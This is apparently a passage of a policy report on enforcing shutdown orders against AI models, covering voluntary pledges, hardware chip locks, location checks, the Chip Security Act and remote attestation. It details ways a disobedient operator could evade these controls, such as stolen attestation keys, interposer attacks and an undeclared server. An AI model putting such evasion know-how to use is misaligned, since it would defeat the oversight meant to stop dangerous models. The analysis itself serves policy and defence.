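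A regulator can learn little from a compliance rate unless it covers the agents that matter. A company could truthfully report that 99% of its agents obey a stop signal even if the other 1% includes every agent it runs for its own research. A more useful test would give agents a reason not to stop, for example by sending the signal when they are close to finishing a task or after their operator has told them to keep going.

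Compliance with an order to stop may well be lower than ordinary compliance rates suggest. Chen and colleagues summarise earlier research on robots.txt in which scrapers complied less as the rules became stricter. An order to stop altogether is stricter than a request to leave, which is itself much stricter than a request to slow down.

### Pledges from Seoul to the White House

A company's promise to stop is a voluntary signal that the company both sends and receives. It chooses the conditions for stopping, monitors for them and decides whether they have been met.

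At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The promise concerned what companies would build and release, though some news reports called it a kill switch. It gave nobody else a say in whether a model had crossed a threshold.

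The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check this, and it was soon clear that several had missed the deadline. The promise not to build a dangerous model was much harder to check, because outsiders can't tell a careful company from one that never declares that it has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy contained a stricter pledge, which committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead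 on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its competitors continue, less careful companies may end up building the same dangerous models. But the pressure to cut corners is greatest when competition is closest, so the revised pledge is weakest when people would most want a company to keep it. Anthropic did pause some of its higher-risk training in August, after dropping the promise, but outsiders now have less to hold the company to if it decides not to stop.

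The change was lawful, although such pledges now have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Misleading the public about a promise can also count as deception under American consumer law. However, a company that expects to break a promise can withdraw it first, because SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and explain the change. This disclosure has some value, but the law doesn't require the company to stop.

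The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) and Forbes (*White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

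The accord does well on one part of the GPC test, since everyone knows who signed it. Outsiders could also check fairly easily whether a company has appointed an auditor or set up a committee. But a company could do all of this without promising to ever stop a model, and the accord has no penalty for doing none of it. Trump has said he will name someone to oversee the arrangement. Without legal power, that person could embarrass a company that kept a dangerous model running. That might be enough to sway a firm that depends on government contracts, but it is much less likely to sway one that thinks the government is wrong.

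### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary measures take effect quickly. On about 17 October 2026, in the middle of the study by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's fetcher began to follow "no-store", an instruction not to keep a copy of a page, without any new legislation. Under the House's Kill Switch Act, officials would have months to write the rules and the voluntary technical standards. A company that agreed to honour a stop signal could start within weeks, but it could also withdraw as quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the language about complying with robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User.

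Private companies can sometimes enforce a signal before the law does. Cloudflare, which sits between visitors and more than 20% of web domains, keeps a list of verified bots, and a bot that abuses Cloudflare's signals about the use of content loses that status. For websites that join its network from 15 September 2026 onwards, Cloudflare also blocks AI agents by default on pages with advertisements. An AI company that depends on reading the web therefore has a reason to follow Cloudflare's rules. These measures work less well against fetchers that disguise themselves, and they can only keep an agent away from websites, so they wouldn't affect an agent working inside a hospital's network.

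Shared formats may be the best reason to develop stop signals now. In an emergency, a government might need to tell six operators and several cloud companies to stop the same model, and each could easily misread a hurried letter. A standard message could identify the model, all the names under which companies serve it, the action required, the deadline and the expiry date. It could carry a digital signature, a code that lets the recipient confirm who sent it and reject forgeries. It could also require a timestamped receipt. A standard message wouldn't compel an unwilling operator to act, but it would make it much harder for the operator to claim later that it hadn't received or understood the order.

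A later law could require operators to honour the format, much as California did with GPC. But voluntary work can also become a reason to delay such a law. The Do Not Track working group spent more than seven years without agreeing on what its signal meant, and companies kept tracking people throughout. By contrast, California created the right to refuse before GPC existed, and engineers had the signal ready within the law's first year.

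## Locks built into AI chips

A hardware lock would stop an AI chip from working unless somebody other than its owner kept authorising it. Unlike a stop marker or a pledge, it wouldn't depend on the operator being willing to obey. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, says its products contain no such lock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

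Two American reports from 2024 did much to start the discussion. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building controls into AI chips. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined two such controls, a licence that expires and a limit on which other chips a chip can connect to. Both reports were mainly about keeping exported chips away from foreign adversaries, and the same controls may work less well for stopping a dangerous model.

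### How a licence keeps a chip running

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) contains the most detailed public design. The design uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The authority that controls the lock keeps a private key secret and uses it to sign licences. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. The factory would build the public key into the circuit so that nobody could replace it later.

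1. The chip generates a random number, called a nonce, and its owner sends this number to the authority.
2. If the authority approves further use, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The chip checks the signature and the nonce. It rejects a forged licence, an old one, or one meant for another chip.
4. If the licence is valid, the chip adds a set amount to a counter.
5. Every operation subtracts one from the counter, and at zero the chip stops.

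The chip stops by itself when its authorization runs out, even if it has been stolen and hidden, so the authority never has to send it a message to stop. Petrie chose this arrangement because no such message could reliably reach a chip that its owner has disconnected from the internet and shielded from radio signals.

The counter also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a power cut a whole data centre would need new licences before it could do any work. Because the counter measures work instead of time, a "30-day licence" allows enough operations for 30 days at full speed. An owner who expected to be refused a new licence could run the chips at half speed to make the current one last 60 days.

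Each chip would have thousands of these locks, which Petrie calls security blocks. Each block would have its own counter and control a small but essential job, such as directing data left or right. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million. That is only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

### Why a quick stop risks an outage

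Suppose an authority issues 30-day licences and decides on 1 June to stop a company's chips. A chip that renewed its licence that morning can keep working until 1 July. If the company's renewals are spread evenly over the month, the chips run for another 15 days on average. Only a tenth have stopped after three days, which is how long the attack on Hugging Face in July lasted, and only a third after ten days.

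A chip with a one-day licence would stop working within a day of its last renewal. If the renewal service failed for more than a day, every chip would stop, even those whose owners had done nothing wrong, including chips that hospitals rely on.

Renewing early doesn't solve this. If chips hold seven-day licences and renew them daily, they can keep running through a six-day failure of the service, but they can also run for at least six days after the authority refuses to renew. A chip can't distinguish a refusal from a broken connection, so an operator the authority wants to stop can also use any time allowed for repairs. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

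A licence lock is therefore too slow for most emergencies, but it could work against a company that has ignored an order for weeks. Even then, a government can usually act faster inside its own borders by sending officers to cut the power. Petrie accepts that physical control of data centres is the most straightforward method. Locks would be more useful where that control is missing, as with stolen chips or chips in a country with little oversight.

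### Stop commands, location checks and connection limits

Expiring licences are one of several ways to restrict a chip from a distance.

| Design | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence | The chip stops when its authorisation runs out | Works on hidden or disconnected chips | Slow, and a failed renewal service causes an outage |
| Remote stop command | The chip stops when it receives a signed message | Could act in seconds | The owner can block the message |
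| Location check | The chip proves roughly where it is | Cheap, and works on some present chips | Doesn't stop anything by itself |
| Connection limit | The chip exchanges data only with an approved group | Can block large training runs but allow small jobs | A small group may still be able to run a powerful model |

An authority could combine a stop command with expiring licences. The command would quickly stop chips that operators had left connected, and the rest would stop when their licences expired. A partial version could slow chips down instead of stopping them, which would give customers more time to move to a fallback.

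Location checks rely on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing couldn't answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 40 milliseconds. The chip's owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer unless somebody copied the chip's identity to a machine near the server.

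Location verification is a good way to detect that a chip has been moved from Malaysia to China. It is much less useful against a dangerous model running in a data centre where the chips are supposed to be, although inspectors could use a record of chip locations to find the site.

Connection limits are part of the work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a general security system that could enforce different rules as needs changed. Its companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering. One option places a secure processor on the chip's network link to control the data going in and out. Another uses encryption to form chips into fixed groups.

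These limits work better for restricting training than inference. A rule that limited groups to 256 chips would hinder training a leading model on thousands of chips, but someone with a copy of the finished weights could still run it. A trillion-weight model that takes up two terabytes would fit in the memory of 25 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, though running it would require some extra memory.

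### What present chips contain

Recent Nvidia chips already have some of the parts a lock would need. They can prove their identity, and they contain security hardware and small processors that manage the rest of the chip. Petrie had earlier proposed a licence lock that would use this hardware and need only new firmware, the low-level software a manufacturer supplies with a chip. This would be the quickest version to introduce, but a skilled attacker might defeat it by breaking a single component. Owners could also refuse to install the new firmware on chips already in service.

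The 10,000 separate blocks would require new chips, which take years to design, test and manufacture. Petrie and Aarne also consider retrofitting existing chips by adding security hardware around them, perhaps inside a protective enclosure. Somebody would have to visit every data centre to install this hardware.

The closest product to a built-in lock in wide commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia (2026) presents as a way for customers to monitor and optimise large numbers of chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software works on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and sends information from the server to Nvidia's cloud service. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also checks cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

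Fleet Intelligence can report where a chip is but can't disable it, as Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. It was optional at first, so a smuggler could choose not to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. This shows that monitoring is possible on a fairly large scale, but not that it works against an owner who tries to falsify the tool's reports.

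### A chip in its owner's building

Engineers use three related terms for protection against physical attack. Tamper resistance is how hard it is to alter a device. Tamper evidence means an alteration leaves traces, such as a broken seal. Tamper response means the device reacts, for example by erasing its keys when somebody opens the case.

A payment terminal can combine all three. A criminal who wants to alter one in a shop may have only a few minutes before somebody notices, and the shopkeeper usually wants the terminal to stay secure. With an AI chip, the person trying to alter it may be its owner, who can work on it for months in a private laboratory, control its power supply, and buy more chips to practise on. In that case, nobody in the building will report a broken seal, so tamper evidence is only useful if inspectors visit.

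A chip can't respond to tampering while it is switched off unless it has a separate source of power. If the response permanently destroyed the chip, every false alarm would also be very expensive. Petrie proposes a milder response to attacks in which somebody briefly disturbs a circuit's voltage, or fires a laser at it, to make it skip a check. A detector would reset the block's counter to zero, so after a false alarm the owner would need a new licence but not a new chip.

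The main protection in this design is the number of blocks. Breaking one part of a chip can ruin its calculations, so an attacker has to disable the locks without damaging the circuits next to them. If each attempt on a block had a 99.9% chance of success, an attacker would succeed on all 10,000 blocks in only about one chip in 22,000. The most common tools for editing circuits are also too coarse for the features of a modern AI chip.

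However, that calculation assumes each attempt is independent. A design mistake would be present in every copy of the block, and an attacker who found it might defeat them all at once. Petrie therefore recommends several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use different cryptography or none at all. Auditors would also need to check that no computation can bypass the blocks, and to take apart a sample of finished chips in case someone at the factory had added a backdoor.

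An attacker could also steal the authority's private key and issue unlimited licences without tampering with the chip. Requiring several organisations to approve each signature would make this harder, and using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage.

Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes from analyzing a proposed circuit, not from attacking a manufactured one. Stopping a government with its own chip industry would be harder, and the paper treats this as a more ambitious goal.

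### The chips already sold

Even a perfect lock would not control chips sold without one. The table starts with an invented stock of 10 million unlocked chips and assumes the total doubles every year. It does not account for chips that wear out or are retired.

| Years since the first locked chip | All chips | Unlocked, if every new chip has a lock | Unlocked, if one new chip in five has none |
|---|---|---|---|
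| 0 | 10 million | 10 million (100%) | 10 million (100%) |
| 1 | 20 million | 10 million (50%) | 12 million (60%) |
| 2 | 40 million | 10 million (25%) | 16 million (40%) |
| 3 | 80 million | 10 million (12.5%) | 24 million (30%) |

If the total number of chips doubles every year and every new chip has a lock, the unlocked share after three years is 1/2³, or 12.5%. That still leaves 10 million unlocked chips, enough for a thousand clusters of 10,000. The share matters if the aim is to control most of the world's computing power, but the number of unlocked chips matters more if the aim is to prevent anyone from running one dangerous model.

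Growth could be faster than this. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, the unlocked share of computing power would fall to about 8% after three years. Unlocked chips would also become slower and more expensive to run than newer ones, so their owners would gradually replace them.

If designers need two years to produce the first locked chip, the number of unlocked chips will grow from 10 million to 40 million in the meantime. Three years after that, the unlocked share will again be 12.5%, but there will be four times as many unlocked chips as there would have been without the delay. Buyers who expected the rule might also stockpile the last unlocked generation.

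The last column assumes that some manufacturers don't take part, so one new chip in five has no lock. The number of unlocked chips then keeps rising, and their share never falls below 20%. An American rule would therefore need cooperation from other countries that make AI chips, or it would mostly lock American chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring security measures for exported AI chips, but not locks. In 2025, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). But the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored that May, focused on tracking.

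A redraft dated 15 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), then softened the bill. It appears to remove a planned study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. It also adds a clause saying that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip work only in certain places.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need ten more employees and about $12 million through 2031. That is very little for a programme meant to track chips around the world, though companies would do much of the work.

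In June, the bill's Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism". This could be a location check, a regular inspection, or a signed statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. The department could not use the Act to require location checks that need changes to the hardware, and the rules would not apply to chips inside the United States.

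By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to keep it in the final version with minimal changes, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to release the final text and vote on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

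Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, makes two useful criticisms of the March version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner who knows the date could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive. Stronger mechanisms might also take about four years to appear, because the department would have two years to study them and another two to require them. The June text keeps both the periodic inspections and this timeline.

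So the Act would do little to enforce a shutdown order against an American operator. It doesn't cover chips in American data centres, and it doesn't require a mechanism that finds a misplaced chip abroad to stop it. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This would be much closer to a hardware lock.

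### Nvidia, Beijing and the backdoor argument

Nvidia published its main objection to hardware locks in August 2025, while American politicians were proposing to track its chips. China's Cyberspace Administration had also summoned the company to explain whether the H20, a chip it sold in China, had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia published the objection in both English and Chinese.

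In its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it never became popular. Nvidia does not object to monitoring or remote-control software that customers choose to use.

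The argument about a single point of failure is strong. Splitting the signing key among several organisations makes theft harder, but a bug in the renewal software could still stop thousands of innocent customers' chips. The Clipper comparison is less persuasive, because that chip gave the government access to private information, while a licence lock could stop a chip without reading anything on it. The locks would still have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and Petrie admits that this could worry the owner of a data centre deliberately isolated from the internet.

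Nvidia also lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the equipment that uses its chips. This matters less for the current bill, because its June text excludes chips that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centres. But a hospital may depend on a model running in a data centre, so locking only data-centre chips could still endanger patients.

Supporters of the Act reply that Nvidia is attacking something the bill doesn't contain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, which slightly overstates the clause. It prevents officials from using the Act to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit a company from adding one or a later Congress from demanding one.

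The two sides also disagree about whether location checks work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls the technology brittle and untested at scale. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found software-only checks feasible and estimated that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a smuggler who fills a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This is a good argument for using imperfect checks against smuggling, but such checks offer less protection if a few dozen hidden chips are enough to run a dangerous model.

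The industry's position has weakened since then. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. The company's decision on 30 November to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers is better evidence, because a company is unlikely to require a tool it thinks can't work.

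Tracking a chip is still much easier than locking it. Nvidia could accept every location rule in the Act and still oppose kill switches, and its August 2025 statement makes it hard to drop that opposition. If it added a lock that an American agency controlled, Chinese customers who already distrust its chips would have an obvious reason to buy elsewhere.

### Stopping one model on a shared chip

A licence lets a chip perform calculations for any purpose. Suppose Calder, the operator in the shipping example, ignores an order to stop its model. The authority could refuse to renew the licences for Calder's chips, but this would also stop every other model running on them. If Calder rented the chips from a cloud company, other customers might lose their work too. Meanwhile, Calder could copy the model's weights to chips whose licences hadn't expired.

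To prevent this, the authority would need to know which chips were running the model at any moment. Operators often move models between machines, so a week-old list could be badly wrong. A cloud company can suspend one customer's account much more precisely, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of control as currently deployable. Suspension works only if the cloud company cooperates and the operator has no chips of its own.

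Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only particular weights or approved kinds of work. A chip might calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with a list. Changing a single weight would be enough to evade a list of banned models. A list of approved models would be harder to evade, but somebody would have to approve every model that anyone wanted to run on a locked chip, including each small revision. The chip would also need a trustworthy way to verify which software and weights it had loaded.

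## Remote attestation and proof that a model has stopped

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere which software it has loaded. A security chip in the computer signs a statement identifying the software, and the recipient checks the signature and compares the statement with a list of approved programs. A hospital could require this before it sends patient records to another computer. After a shutdown order, a regulator could use it to check what software an operator's servers have loaded without relying on logs that the operator can edit.

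However, each statement covers only the computer that produced it. A regulator enforcing a shutdown needs to know that no computer is running the model, which is much harder to prove.

### From the first program to the signed statement

A server starts in stages. A small program in the machine's permanent memory loads a larger one, the bootloader, which loads the core of the operating system, which can then load everything else. For attestation, each stage calculates a hash of the next before starting it. A hash is a fingerprint of a file, and a locked chip could use the same kind of code to recognise a model's weights.

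Each stage sends the hash, called a measurement, to the security chip. The chip keeps a running value that software can't overwrite. Software can only ask the chip to update the value using this rule:

new value = hash(old value joined to new measurement)

Suppose somebody replaces the bootloader with one that hides unapproved software. The first program measures the false bootloader before starting it, so the running value is wrong from then on. The false bootloader can report false measurements of later stages, but it can't erase the measurement of itself. To restore the expected value, it would have to find a measurement that produces that value, which is far beyond any existing computer. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of a handbook on these security chips, give this one-way calculation as the reason nobody can remove a measurement.

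To check the server, the regulator sends it a nonce, a single-use random number like those used in a licence lock. The security chip signs the nonce and the running value with a private key that should never leave the machine. The regulator uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It checks the nonce so that the operator can't reuse an old statement, then checks that the running value is on its approved list.

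Remote attestation is about two decades old. The *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes companies using it to find which of their own computers were vulnerable to viruses. Those companies controlled the machines and wanted accurate answers, whereas a regulator would be checking machines whose owner might want to deceive it.

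Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the participants standard names in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334). The table applies these names to a shutdown order against Calder, the operator in the shipping example.

| Role | Job | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | Calder's server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device can produce reliable evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
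| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that approved software should produce | A laboratory that has examined the software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values | A government technical office |
| Relying party | Decides what to do about the result | The Department of Homeland Security |

One organisation can fill several of these roles, which could be dangerous here. If Calder supplied the reference values, it could list the software that runs the forbidden model as approved, and its servers would pass every check.

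It also matters whether Calder's server sends its evidence to the verifier or to the department. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server would get a result from the verifier and show it to the department, possibly several times. In the background-check model, the department would receive the evidence and forward it to the verifier. The background-check model seems better for a shutdown, because the department could choose when to ask and would never have to accept a result that Calder had saved from last week.

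### What a passed check leaves open

If Calder's server passes, the department has good evidence that a device with a genuine key loaded approved software when it last started. The server could still be running the forbidden model, because an ordinary operating system will run any model its administrator installs. To rule that out, the approved software would have to be a restricted system that loads only permitted programs and weights.

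The evidence can also be out of date when the signature is new. A nonce proves that the chip signed the statement after the department sent its challenge, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the device may have collected the measurements long before. If a server last started in March, a statement signed in June describes the March start-up. Someone who exploited a bug in April to alter the running software might have left no trace in the measurements. The server's state could also change a second after it signs. Frequent challenges and compulsory restarts would shorten these gaps.

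An inspector also may not know which machine answered. Calder could redirect a challenge meant for one server to a compliant server in the next room. A register that linked each key to a serial number and a position in the building would make this harder. The inspector could also unplug the server and see whether the answers stopped.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, describes a more ambitious form of attestation. An AI chip could sign a certificate for each piece of work, confirming that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. The chip's system software could prevent the owner from running anything without creating a certificate. The regulator would then have a record of what the chip did, not only what it loaded at start-up.

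A limited version of these certificates exists, but it can't yet provide a complete record. An operator might disguise the forbidden weights as other data, or rearrange the calculation to look like a different program. Baker and colleagues list recognising such disguises as an unsolved problem.

None of this reveals a server missing from the register. If Calder has 1,000 registered servers and one undeclared server, all 1,000 can pass legitimately while the undeclared one runs the model.

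### Cheap attacks on protected hardware

Attestation is worthless if somebody steals the signing key. Some servers keep the key inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor designed to protect code and data even from the machine's administrator. The processor encrypts anything from this area before storing it in the server's memory, which sits on separate chips. According to *TEE.fail*, the aim is to let people use remote servers without trusting the companies that run them. A regulator that distrusts those companies seems to need the same protection.

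In 2025, university researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection. Each requires physical access to the server and uses an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory. Keysight (2025) gives the costs of the first two attacks, and The Hacker News (2025) gives the cost of the third.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the researchers compromised |
|---|---|---|
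| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Memory protected by Intel's SGX, which they could both read and change |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | The key that signs SGX's attestation statements |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Keys from newer Intel and AMD systems and, through them, Nvidia's protection for AI chips |

After stealing the key, the WireTap team could forge statements that looked exactly like those from a genuine protected area. An operator with such a key could tell a regulator that a server was running approved software when it was running something else. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment used in the attack was readily available second-hand.

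WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, which newer servers use. In some cases it recovered attestation keys from fully updated machines, so a regulator couldn't solve the problem by requiring the latest software. TEE.fail is also the most relevant of the three to AI. AI servers contain ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and according to SecurityWeek, keys stolen from the processor let an attacker run AI work without the protections.

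A 2026 attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors apparently doesn't require opening the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protection system, cites a paper called *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, whose title describes a "software-only attack" that extracts a secret from these processors. The processors use that secret to derive the keys that sign their attestation statements, so somebody who had it might be able to make an old, vulnerable machine look fully updated. Milan is an older generation, but data centres keep servers for years, and a disobedient operator could choose to keep its oldest ones.

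### Why the makers' exclusion matters

Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide any mitigations.

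Intel said it wouldn't list the two earlier attacks in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, but it also said that a feature of its newer processors offers some additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

This position is reasonable for most customers. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company worries about hackers, and perhaps about a dishonest employee with a password. It has little reason to think the cloud company will take its own servers apart to steal patient records. Guards and locked doors keep most other people away from the hardware.

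A regulator checking Calder has the opposite problem because the likely attacker is the owner, as with a chip lock. A company facing a fine of $5 million a day could easily afford equipment costing $1,000.

Intel recommends that anyone relying on attestation understand how well the owner physically protects the platform, and it explains how owners can prove which machines they control. But if Calder proves that a server is in its own building, the regulator should be more worried about tampering, because Calder has physical access to it.

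In July 2025, before Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail, Baker and colleagues judged that the security features in current and upcoming AI chips were unlikely to be robust. They cite a count by Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. They also describe a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security chip with a high official certification.

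Some evidence suggests that hardware makers can improve security. Baker and colleagues note that bypassing the iPhone's start-up protection was common in the early and mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that are years out of date. AI chips are harder to secure, partly because extra security can reduce speed or delay a product. A hardware flaw may also be impossible to repair after manufacture, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

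Attestation is more useful if inspectors also protect the servers. They could put each one in a sealed case, watch the room with cameras and open a random sample of cases on surprise visits. The known interposer attacks require somebody to get inside the machine, so they would probably leave evidence. Inspectors would need to seal the servers before Calder could steal any keys, ideally as soon as the servers arrive from the factory. They should also accept statements only from registered machines, since Calder could otherwise buy a similar server elsewhere and use its key.

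### One server in a 100-megawatt data centre

Suppose Calder's model has 1.05 trillion weights. Operators often store each weight in one byte to save memory, although two bytes is also common. At one byte each, the weights take up 1.05 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight has 1.128 terabytes. The model just fits, with 78 gigabytes left for the text it is working on. That would be cramped for a public service but could be enough for a small group of agents.

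A server like this draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, which is 0.01% of the electricity used by a 100-megawatt data centre. Even a meter accurate to 0.2%, which is good enough for billing a large customer, could be wrong by 200 kilowatts, enough to power 20 such servers. The cooling system's electricity use would also vary with the weather.

Large-scale training is much easier to see. A training run on 20,000 chips would occupy 2,500 of these servers and draw about 25 megawatts, a quarter of the site's power. If Calder stopped the run and left the chips idle, the reading would fall sharply. If it gave the chips other work, total power use might hardly change, but its pattern probably would. Chips in a training run tend to calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together.

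Power readings can therefore show that large-scale training has ended, but not that every copy of the model has stopped. Heat readings have the same limitation, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. They are still a useful cross-check if Calder might have tampered with the electricity meters.

Putting a meter on every server would solve part of the problem. If Calder claimed that a server drawing 10 kilowatts was broken, an inspector would have good reason to look at it. But if Calder claimed that the server was running a permitted model of similar size, its power use could look normal.

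A regulator would get a clearer answer by ordering the entire site to shut down, since it is much easier to notice one working server among thousands that should be off. The shutdown would also stop everyone else's work there, so it might be justified for an hour during a serious emergency but not as a weekly check.

### Accounting for every chip

To prove that a model isn't running anywhere, a regulator would have to account for all the chips that could run it and all the work those chips do. Baker and colleagues divide this into four tasks, which for Calder would be:

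1. Check that Calder's account of what its chips did is true.
2. Check that the work it reports is allowed.
3. Look for unreported work on the chips that Calder has declared.
4. Look for chips that Calder hasn't declared.

Calder needs to defeat only one of these checks, so it would presumably choose the weakest. If inspectors examined every declared chip perfectly but didn't look for others, Calder could put the model on an undeclared server.

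Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The six layers use, in order, features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors (such as power meters), whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The sensor layer would also involve redoing some of the computation, and tracking chips would cover the fourth task. The table shows how the main methods would deal with Calder's single server.

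| Method | What it is good at | How one server could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Power and heat readings | Detecting large amounts of undeclared work | Its power use is within the margin of error |
| Network taps | Comparing the data that chips exchange with the work an operator reports | The model fits inside one server, so taps between servers see little |
| Recalculating a sample | Finding false entries in an operator's records | Calder never records the work |
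| Chip inventories | Finding large hidden clusters | Eight chips are easy to lose or exempt |
| Staff reports and interviews | Revealing a secret that many people know | Very few people need to know |
| On-site inspection | Examining a suspicious machine directly | It is in a building that nobody inspects |

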